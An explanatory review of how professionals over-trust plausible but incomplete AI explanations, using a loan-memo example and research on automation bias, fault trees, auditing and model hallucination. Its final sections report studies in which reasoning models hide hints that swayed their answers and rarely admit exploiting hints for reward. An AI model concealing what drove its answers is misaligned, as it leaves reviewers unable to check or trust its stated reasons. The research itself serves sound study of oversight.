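# Over-trust in plausible but incomplete AI explanations in professional review

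## What a plausible but incomplete explanation is, and how over-trust is measured

Many professionals now review AI drafts, such as clinical notes, legal briefs and credit memos, before signing, filing or approving them. These drafts usually come with reasons. A *plausible but incomplete explanation* reads as coherent, and may contain only true statements, but leaves out evidence or causes that would change the conclusion. *Over-trust* means accepting AI output more often than its correctness warrants. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers study how such explanations lead to over-trust, mostly by giving people AI advice they know is wrong and counting how often people follow it.

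### Four kinds of error in one loan memo

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to draft credit memos from customer files, and a credit officer checks each memo before the bank lends. One memo recommends a loan to a packaging company and gives three reasons. Sales have grown in each of the last three years. The company has never missed a payment. Its largest customer, which accounts for 60% of sales, signed a five-year contract in March. All three statements are true, but the memo omits a letter in the file, dated May, in which that customer cancels the contract. No officer who had read the letter would approve the loan.

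The missing letter is an *omission*, something the evidence established but the document leaves out. The same memo could contain other errors, each needing a different check. If it quoted an auditor's letter that nobody wrote, that would be *fabrication*, which the officer could discover by looking for the letter. If it gave the length of a three-year contract as five years, that would be a misstatement, which the officer could find by checking the contract. An *unsupported citation* is a real source cited for a claim it does not support. For example, the memo might cite the audited accounts for the clean payment record when the accounts contain nothing about late payments. A hurried check stops once the officer has found the accounts, but catching the error requires reading them and judging whether they support the claim.

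In all of these variants, the memo contains something the officer can start checking from, such as a name, a figure or a reference. Nothing in the memo points to the cancellation letter. The officer discovers the cancellation by going through the file, or by calling to check that the contract is still in force because experience has taught them to do so for a contract this important. Either way, the officer repeats much of the work that the memo was supposed to save.

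An omission counts only if the missing item would change the conclusion, since any summary leaves out most of the file. Judging this takes patience and knowledge of lending, and two competent officers may disagree about a borderline item. Omissions are therefore harder to count than invented sources.

Researchers' terms for AI errors mostly describe errors that are visible in the text. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) collects about a dozen kinds of LLM error from the literature, including false dates, invented or misattributed sources, and valid premises that lead to invalid conclusions. All of them concern what the text contains rather than what it omits. In the paper's three-round trial, evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently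 than ever* makes a stronger claim, that users easily catch obvious inventions but miss plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. This is a reasonable guess given how the checks for each kind of error differ, but it needs evidence from reviewers who faced both kinds.

### Where an AI explanation comes from

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that produces answers and explanations in ordinary language. It learns its own strategies from the training data instead of following rules its developers wrote for its answers, and it produces a response one word at a time. When someone asks it for reasons, it produces more text in the same way. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, stress that while the model is writing its reasons, it has no access to information about how it reached the answer.

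A small example shows the difference between the two. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal computations of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku on simple tasks, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened when it added 36 and 59. One computational path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. Asked how it got there, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The description is sound arithmetic, and it resembles the many human explanations in the training data. It is not how the model did the sum. (The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the account of the parallel paths is itself partial.)

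Herrewijnen and colleagues use two standard terms, *plausibility* for how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* for how accurately it reflects the process behind the answer. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

These explanations do carry some information about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short cases to judge, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted how each model would answer a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. The explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose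 to let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would avoid taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

An explanation can be faithful to the model's reasoning and still be incomplete. If the bank's system gave no weight to the cancellation letter, a faithful account of its reasoning would omit the letter, but the officer needs to know what is in the file. Training also favours accounts that sound complete even when the evidence is thin, so the officer cannot tell from the memo's tone that something is missing.

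### Automation bias and its two forms

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence. Short definitions often leave out the second part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, defines the term as a tendency to trust AI outputs "without sufficient scrutiny". Research on human–automation interaction, much of it on aviation and industrial control, separates two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. This differs from an omission in the sense used above, which is a gap in the AI's text, but such a gap often leads the reader to make an error of omission.

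*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both forms in one experiment. In it, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one harmful prescription. When the system gave no alerts, the students missed the harmful prescription in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8.3%. In a third group of scenarios, the system gave no alert about the harmful prescription but raised one about a safe prescription. The students then missed the harmful prescription in 77.8% of scenarios. They also withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

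The experimenters had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check against a drug reference, which was available on the prescribing screens. A weakness of the design is that the missing alert and the false alert always occurred together. Some students may have missed the harmful prescription because the false alert distracted them, not because they took the missing alert to mean the prescription was safe. Even so, they did worse with a faulty aid than with no aid. The credit officer is in a similar position, and a memo may be harder to resist than an alert system because it looks like a full account of the case.

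### Measuring over-trust

To measure over-trust, someone must establish which AI outputs are sound, independently of the reviewer. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong or incomplete outputs that reviewers accept. The *catch rate* is the share of those outputs that they reject or correct, so it equals one minus the false acceptance rate. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that reviewers reject or flag as wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts the literature's terms "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice.

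A catch rate means little by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's use of AI, therefore argues for measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

In a hypothetical example, a team of officers reviews 100 memos, 20 flawed and 80 sound, with only the AI's recommendations. A comparable team then reviews the same memos with the AI's explanations attached.

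| | Recommendation only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed memos caught (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Flawed memos accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Sound memos accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| False alarms (of 80) | 10 | 4 |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 12.5% | 5% |

Overall accuracy counts the flawed memos caught plus the sound memos accepted. That is 12 + 70 for the first team and 6 + 76 for the second, or 82 in both cases. But the catch rate has fallen by half, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would miss the effect of the explanations. The second team is more willing to accept both sound and flawed memos, so it raises six fewer false alarms but misses six more flawed memos. The bank now approves 90 memos, including 14 flawed ones, compared with 78 before, including 8 flawed ones. If a bad loan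 costs more than a needless second look, the bank is worse off.

The general relation is short. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are flawed, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Then

accuracy = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

When 20% of outputs are flawed, accuracy stays the same if the false alarm rate drops by one percentage point and the catch rate drops by four. When only 5% are flawed, the same drop in false alarms offsets a nineteen-point drop in the catch rate. Accuracy therefore becomes a worse guide to over-trust as the AI improves. An officer who approved every memo unread would catch no flawed ones, but would be 80% accurate in the first case and 95% accurate in the second.

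*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not improve the team's accuracy beyond what it achieved with the AI's answer and confidence score. Some researchers still judge human–AI teams mainly by joint accuracy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to studies that test only whether a person and AI together outperform the person alone, and so don't measure how much people over-relied on the AI.

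Employers usually know less than experimenters about which explanations are flawed. A bank can count how many memos its officers approve, but it finds out which were flawed only when loans fail, and sometimes not even then. Employers can address this by planting known errors among real cases. If the planted error is an omission, the missing evidence also has to be somewhere the reviewer could find it, because otherwise they could catch the error only by luck.

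### Why stated trust does not show it

Studies often ask reviewers how much they trust the AI, which is easier than planting errors. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and point out that either can occur without the other. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly because it agrees with them.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short patient cases with an AI recommendation. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a seven-point scale for trust, transparency and likelihood of acting on it. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants rated these about 0.8 points lower on average than the correct ones,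 so as a group they noticed a problem, but they still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, a false acceptance rate of 50%. They rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 16.5%.

The trust ratings alone would suggest that these clinicians were well calibrated. The acceptance rates are fairly robust. The researchers counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections, and leaving those out changes the rates only to 51.7% and 13.2%. The rates may not carry over to practice, because the panel company did not verify licences, the cases were fictional, and a clinic would not keep an AI that is wrong more than half the time. But participants still accepted half of the wrong advice, even though they had good reason to become wary: after every case they learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and won or lost points accordingly.

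### What the 2025 review of automation bias found

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies published between 2015 and 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. They found that professional experience was the most important protection against automation bias, but did not prevent it entirely. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on mammograms and found that wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% for the inexperienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the very experienced. Experience reduced errors of commission in that study, but errors of omission were similar in every group. Romeo and Conti concluded that people over-rely on AI more when verification is hard and workload is high, and that those who check more thoroughly make better decisions. In one study of hiring decisions, telling people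 that the AI could err made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not. The review also found that explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users without improving decisions, and that both very technical and very simple explanations could strengthen misplaced trust.

Three of the 35 studies found no general deference to the machine. Their participants, police officers in one case, followed advice that matched what they already believed and doubted the rest, which suggests that some of what researchers label automation bias is ordinary confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti left conference papers out of their review and admit that their search terms missed relevant studies. Most of the systems they cover gave a diagnosis, a score or an alert, and few gave an extended written argument. Few studies in the wider literature tested professionals. Of the 22 studies of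 appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis analysed, 20 tested novices.

One result in the review differs from its general conclusion about explanations and suggests when they might help. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked online workers to solve mazes with an AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that turn-by-turn directions did not reduce over-reliance, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. A picture of the maze with the AI's route drawn on it did reduce over-reliance, most of all in the hardest mazes, because workers could see at a glance where the route ran through a wall. If a memo leaves out a cancelled contract, the officer cannot spot the error this way, because the omission is not visible in the memo.

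## How people overlook missing causes in fault trees, one-sided cases and audits

Psychologists and accounting researchers studied how people read incomplete accounts long before people asked language models to explain their answers. In these experiments, people wrote the accounts and experimenters chose what to leave out, so the results concern readers rather than AI. They apply to the credit officer because the officer also has to notice missing information.

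### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The failure is at the top, the main groups of causes branch out below it, and each branch lists specific causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a tree for a car that will not start. Six of its branches covered the battery charge, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism, and a seventh covered "all other problems".

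Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures to start a car belonged under each branch. Those who saw the full tree put 7.8% under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. Removing these branches does not make the failures less common, so the second group should have put them under "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%. They put only 14% there. They attributed most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

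Experienced mechanics did better, but they still gave "all other problems" about half the share it should have had. Lack of knowledge is very unlikely to explain this, since any mechanic knows that ignition systems fail.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three possible reasons for such low estimates. People may not think of causes that the tree leaves out. They may be unsure what a branch covers, and so count a faulty ignition coil under "other engine problems". Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. This trust is reasonable when the author is usually thorough, and a credit officer may come to place the same trust in an AI system that has produced many good memos.

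Fischhoff and his co-authors also found that people judged a branch of the tree more important when it was split into two, although adding detail throughout the tree had little effect. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky's *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* describes a more general pattern, in which spelling out the components of a hypothesis usually raises its judged probability and spelling out the alternatives lowers it. A memo that divides the case for a loan into sales, payment record and contract, but puts all the risks in one line, may therefore make the loan look safer than the same facts would in another layout.

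### One side of a lawsuit

The people who saw the shortened tree did not know that anything was missing, so their results don't show how people judge evidence they know is incomplete. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested this in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*. In the study, 137 students read about six legal disputes, simplified from real cases. In one, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for talking to employees on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest. Everyone read a neutral summary of the facts. Some students, the "jurors", then read both sides' arguments and voted. Others read one side's arguments, or none, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

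The experimenters made the task easier by repeatedly telling students who had read only one side's arguments that the jurors had seen more. The arguments also added no facts to the summary, and a reader could guess most of what the other side would argue. Even so, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The jurors, who made the same prediction about one another, averaged 11.3.

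To measure confidence, the researchers asked each student for a range of votes that they were 90% sure contained the true number. One-sided readers gave ranges averaging 10.4 votes, and jurors gave ranges averaging 11.1. The one-sided readers should have given wider ranges than the jurors, because they had to guess one side's arguments as well as the vote.

The bias was larger when 203 other students watched actors deliver the arguments on video, for nearly four minutes a side. Plaintiff-only viewers predicted 12.6 votes and defendant-only viewers 7.7. Both groups were also more confident than the jurors, again giving narrower ranges. The evidence that hearing one side reduced accuracy is weaker. One-sided predictions were generally a little worse, but in the written version defendant-only readers did as well as jurors, and in the video version the difference was not statistically significant.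 The bias was greatest where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is where a reader most needs to hear the other side.

In a further experiment with 149 students, Brenner and colleagues asked half of them, before they made their prediction, whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. On average, students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. The main problem was therefore that students did not consider the other side carefully unless asked, rather than that they had a low opinion of it.

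A credit officer could ask the same question about a memo in a few seconds. Asking it would probably make the officer less confident, but it would not uncover the cancelled contract, because the officer has no summary of the facts to help identify what is missing. Two-sided explanations, covered in a later section, go further by giving the reader arguments both for and against the AI's answer.

### Coherent stories and added detail

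Brenner and colleagues suggest that people's confidence depends mainly on how consistent their information is. Arguments from one side agree with each other, but adding the other side's arguments introduces conflict. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had already developed a similar theory of jury decisions, called the *story model*. In this theory, jurors arrange the evidence into a story about who did what and why, rather than adding it up item by item. They also learn which verdicts the law allows, and choose the one that best fits the story.

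A juror's confidence in a story of what happened depends on its *coverage*, which is how much of the evidence it accounts for, and its *coherence*. A coherent story does not contradict itself, fits what the juror knows about the world, and has no gaps. Confidence falls if another story fits equally well. In a 1988 experiment, Pennington and Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence from a murder trial in different orders. 78% voted to convict when the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, compared with 31% when the defence's evidence followed the order of events and the prosecution's came witness by witness.

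Coverage is a reasonable test in a courtroom, where the opposing lawyer introduces evidence that the prosecution's story must then explain. It is a poor test of an AI-drafted memo, because the system that wrote the story also selected the evidence. The loan memo accounts for every fact it mentions. Its coherence is no more informative, since the cancellation letter is the one document that would have spoiled the story. (Consistency across several judging criteria may be a similar cue for innovation screeners, whom a later section discusses.)

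Adding detail can make a story more coherent, but it cannot make the whole story more probable. For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every situation in which both are true is one in which A is true. "The company's sales will grow" is therefore at least as probable as "The company's largest customer will open a new plant, and the company's sales will grow". The longer version may still seem likelier, because it tells the reader how the growth would come about. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension, and gave an average more than three times as high.

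The loss of probability adds up quickly over a chain of events. Suppose a forecast of higher profits requires the customer to open the plant on time, order more packaging and pay promptly, and requires the company to have enough capacity and keep its costs down. If each step has a 90% chance and the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

or 59%. A reader who finds every step convincing may not notice that the forecast is only slightly better than a coin toss. Independence matters here. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the probability could be as high as 90%, and in the worst case it is 50%.

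Some added details support a conclusion instead of adding another condition that must turn out to be true. An audited sales figure, for example, is evidence for a forecast and can make it more probable. The reader has to ask which kind each detail is.

Studies suggest that people often like complicated explanations. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes research by Zemla and colleagues in which participants rated explanations about history, health, law and social policy more highly when those explanations included several causes. This preference may be reasonable, since most events in those fields have several causes, but it also means a writer can make an explanation more appealing by adding causes without checking them.

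Brown University (2011) reported experiments by Sloman, Fernbach and Darlow in which people who read weak evidence for a prediction sometimes thought it less likely than people who read no evidence. The researchers call this the weak evidence effect. In one example, the prediction is that hybrid and electric cars will become widespread, and the evidence is a Senate bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit. One explanation is that readers consider only whether $250 is enough and forget the other reasons to buy such a car. If so, they neglect unnamed causes much as the participants in the fault-tree experiment did, but here the neglect makes them too sceptical.

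### What auditors accept from their clients

Auditors have to judge other people's explanations. In an *analytical procedure*, they compare a company's figures with what they would expect from earlier years or related accounts. *AU Section 329A*, an archived standard of the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, lists reasons the figures can differ from expectations, including unusual transactions, changes in the business, random fluctuations and misstatements. When a figure looks odd, the auditor usually asks the client, who may offer an innocent reason. Accepting that reason when the accounts are wrong is a false acceptance.

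An auditor needs to know whether the proposed cause was present and whether it was *sufficient*, meaning large enough to produce the change. Fischhoff, in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that people tend to consider only whether it was present. In one example, a person has stolen office supplies from work, and participants choose whether "the person was poor" or "the person was unreliable" better explains the theft. Other groups answered other questions about the same pairs, such as which cause made the theft more likely, which made the more coherent narrative, and which was more likely to be true of someone who had stolen. Answers to the last question best predicted which explanation people preferred.

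People judged P(cause | event), the probability of the cause given the event, whereas most theories of explanation call for P(event | cause), the probability of the event given the cause. The result also qualifies the story model, because coherence predicted people's preferences less accurately in this study. However, the different questions usually led to the same answer, so Fischhoff had to select 30 items on which the answers differed.

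Experienced auditors can make a similar mistake even when they have the relevant numbers. In *The role of incentives to manage earnings and quantification in auditors' evaluations*, Anderson, Kadous and Koonce (2004) gave 113 of them a manager's innocent explanation for an unexpected change in revenue. The researchers varied whether the explanation included figures and whether the managers had incentives to manipulate earnings. They expected both to matter, but only the incentives did. When manipulation seemed unlikely, the auditors ignored what the figures showed about whether the cause was enough to explain the change. This is worrying for the review of AI drafts because an AI system has no bonus that depends on this year's profit, so a reviewer who is used to looking for motives may see no reason to check the figures.

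Writing about an explanation can strengthen or weaken a reviewer's belief in it. In *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, Koonce (1990) asked auditors to consider a harmless cause for an unusual change in a company's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs. Auditors who wrote down why the cause might be right came to believe in it more, while those who wrote down why it might be wrong came to believe in it less. When auditors did both, the second task seemed to have more influence, though Koonce treats this result as tentative. A bank that wants its officers to test a memo may therefore make them more certain of it by asking them to write down why they agree.

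The credit officer's position is most like that of a senior auditor reviewing a junior colleague's work. This second look has advantages. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review*, cites a study by Libby and Trotman in which reviewers remembered more of the information that conflicted with the first auditor's conclusion than of the information that supported it. Ballou's own experiment tested reviewers from two international accounting firms, all with specialist knowledge of financial services. An aid designed to help them recall relevant knowledge made them less likely to wrongly accept a client's explanation. An instruction to write review notes, which was standard practice, made them more likely to do so. When reviewers received both the aid and the instruction, the two effects cancelled out.

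Ballou suggests that the reason is limited attention. Reviewers also check whether the papers are legible, the arithmetic is right and the documentation is complete, and writing notes on all this leaves them less capacity to think about other causes. This would reconcile his result with Koonce's, because her auditors had to write an argument against one particular explanation, while his reviewers could comment on anything in their notes.

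### A true cause that explains a quarter of the change

Suppose the packaging company's gross margin has fallen from 40% to 36%, and the AI-drafted memo attributes the fall to a rise in the price of resin, the company's main raw material. The officer checks the invoices and finds that resin did become 10% more expensive. Many reviewers would stop checking at this point, because the price rise is real, came at the right time and would reduce the margin.

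To test whether the higher resin price explains the whole fall in margin, the officer first expresses that fall in dollars. Sales this year were $50 million. At last year's margin, the goods would have cost $30 million to make, but they cost $32 million, so there is $2 million to explain. The officer then works out how much the higher resin price added. The company spent $5.5 million on resin this year, and the same amount of resin would have cost $5 million at last year's price, so the price increase added $0.5 million.

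| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Production cost this year | 32.0 |
| Expected cost at last year's 40% margin | 30.0 |
| Increase to explain | 2.0 |
| Increase due to the resin price | 0.5 |
| Still unexplained | 1.5 |

The share of the change that the cause explains is

0.5 ÷ 2.0 = 25%

so three of the four percentage points still need an explanation. The company may have given its largest customer discounts to stop it from leaving, or someone may have stolen or miscounted stock. These possibilities matter for the loan. Resin may become cheaper again next year, but a company that must cut its prices to keep its main customer has a lasting problem.

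The $1.5 million is in effect an "all other problems" branch, but the officer has calculated its size instead of guessing it. Fischhoff's participants had no such figure. The calculation shows that a cause is missing and how large it is, but does not identify it.

The check can't show that a large enough cause is the right one, and it can miss causes that work in opposite directions. If the company also saved $0.4 million on electricity, the increase to explain is $2.4 million. Journal of Accountancy advises auditors to consider all the likely causes of an unexpected change and then test them, and warns against failing to recognise patterns across several fluctuations. Stolen stock, for instance, might also show up in the inventory records. The check also needs a measured outcome, such as a margin. The officer has no total from which to subtract the memo's three reasons for lending, so the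 check can't reveal the cancellation letter.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

After this calculation, the officer should write that the cause of most of the fall is unknown. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

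In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for people without AI.

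| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment rule stated once | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| AI on request, reminder at every question | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| AI answer always shown, reminder at every question | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

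Participants who had the AI gave fewer correct answers in total than those who didn't, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. They were also far more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without payment was 75.9 on a 100-point scale with AI and 29.6 without it.

Payment helped somewhat. With payment, participants asked the AI for fewer answers (4.53 out of six instead of 5.27 in the experiment with reminders and optional advice) and were right more often. With reminders, payment also led those who had the AI to decline more often, but still far less than people without it. Payment raised people's willingness to decline by similar amounts with and without the AI, although the researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect.

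Even with payment, relying on the AI was costly. In the experiment that always showed the AI's answer, paid participants declined 7% of questions, got 14% right and got 79% wrong. These rates work out to an average loss of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without AI.

Trusting an AI on film trivia was reasonable, because leading models such as GPT-5.5 often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly because the advice was almost always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Still, people who fully trusted the advice would have asked for it just as often with money at stake, so the effect of payment suggests that some had doubts they acted on only when mistakes cost them money.

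The stakes were very low by professional standards, and all the questions were about films. The researchers did not record whether participants checked the answers elsewhere, and they did not test an AI that is usually right. People would have better reason to trust such an AI and fewer chances to learn when they shouldn't.

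## Why models give complete-sounding explanations on thin evidence

In the film-trivia experiments, the AI model answered questions that it nearly always got wrong. This is partly because the scoring used to train and test models often favours a guess over an admission of ignorance. Explanations can also leave out whatever decided the answer, and the people and AI systems that grade answers may reward a convincing argument they cannot check. The evidence for these causes varies in strength, and little of it concerns omissions directly.

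### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such answers follow from ordinary training and testing.

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, a stage they call pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof starts from the fact that a model that writes text can also sort true statements from false ones, by checking whether it gives a statement a high enough probability. If it sorts badly, it must also write falsehoods. Roughly,

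error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

provided that there are many more wrong answers than right ones, and that the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. Birthdays are hard to sort because no pattern separates the right date from the other 364. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

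A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, and later training could teach it to do so. But most of the tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Its expected score from guessing is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and its score from abstaining is 0. However unsure the model is, guessing never scores worse.

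Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, and the same guess has an expected score of

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

so the model does better to abstain. (The paper lists the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

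| Chance of being right | Guess, plain accuracy | Guess, with penalty | Abstain, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

The penalty makes the threshold the break-even point. If *p* is the chance of being right, guessing beats abstaining when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Letting a model search for documents does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the model's score when the search finds nothing useful.

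The calculation shows what the scoring rewards. How much of models' actual guessing the scoring explains has to be inferred, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new rule to see whether it guessed less. Their examples are also wrong answers rather than incomplete ones, though the same scoring could plausibly encourage incomplete explanations. A grader looking for a cause would give a point to the memo that attributed the packaging company's lower margin to resin, even though resin explained only a quarter of the fall. The same grader might give nothing to a memo that described most of the fall as unexplained.

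Another proposal changes the reward used in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence. Confidence is scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A wrong answer scores about 0.90 when stated with 95% confidence and 0.09 when stated with 30%. A model trained this way may still guess, but the reward favors labeling the guess as one.

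### Hints that decide an answer and go unmentioned

A credit file might contain a note from the branch manager saying the loan should be approved. If the AI system recommends the loan because of the note, but its memo cites only sales and payment history, the loan officer will check those records instead of the note. Experimenters can recreate this situation by adding a hint to a question, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

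In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models disclose the hints that influence their answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of full disclosure. In a related test, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

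Young adapted the experiment to 12 open-weight models, whose developers let others download and run them. He used 498 questions, 300 from a broad test of academic subjects and 198 from a graduate-level science test. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided whether the model openly relied on the hint in each trace.

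| What the hint claimed | Influenced traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more open. The branch manager's note most resembles the professor's opinion, which models left out of their stated reasons almost half the time.

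These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also used a method that accepted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as one about what the professor believes, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of AI judges. This method gave an acknowledgement rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. Nearly every trace with that hint mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A memo could similarly list the manager's note among the documents but argue entirely from sales.

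The higher rates in Young's study do not show that newer models are more open than the two Anthropic tested. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate in Young's was 74.8%. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition, and that the developer may have updated the model. His sample also leaves out the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that many professionals use.

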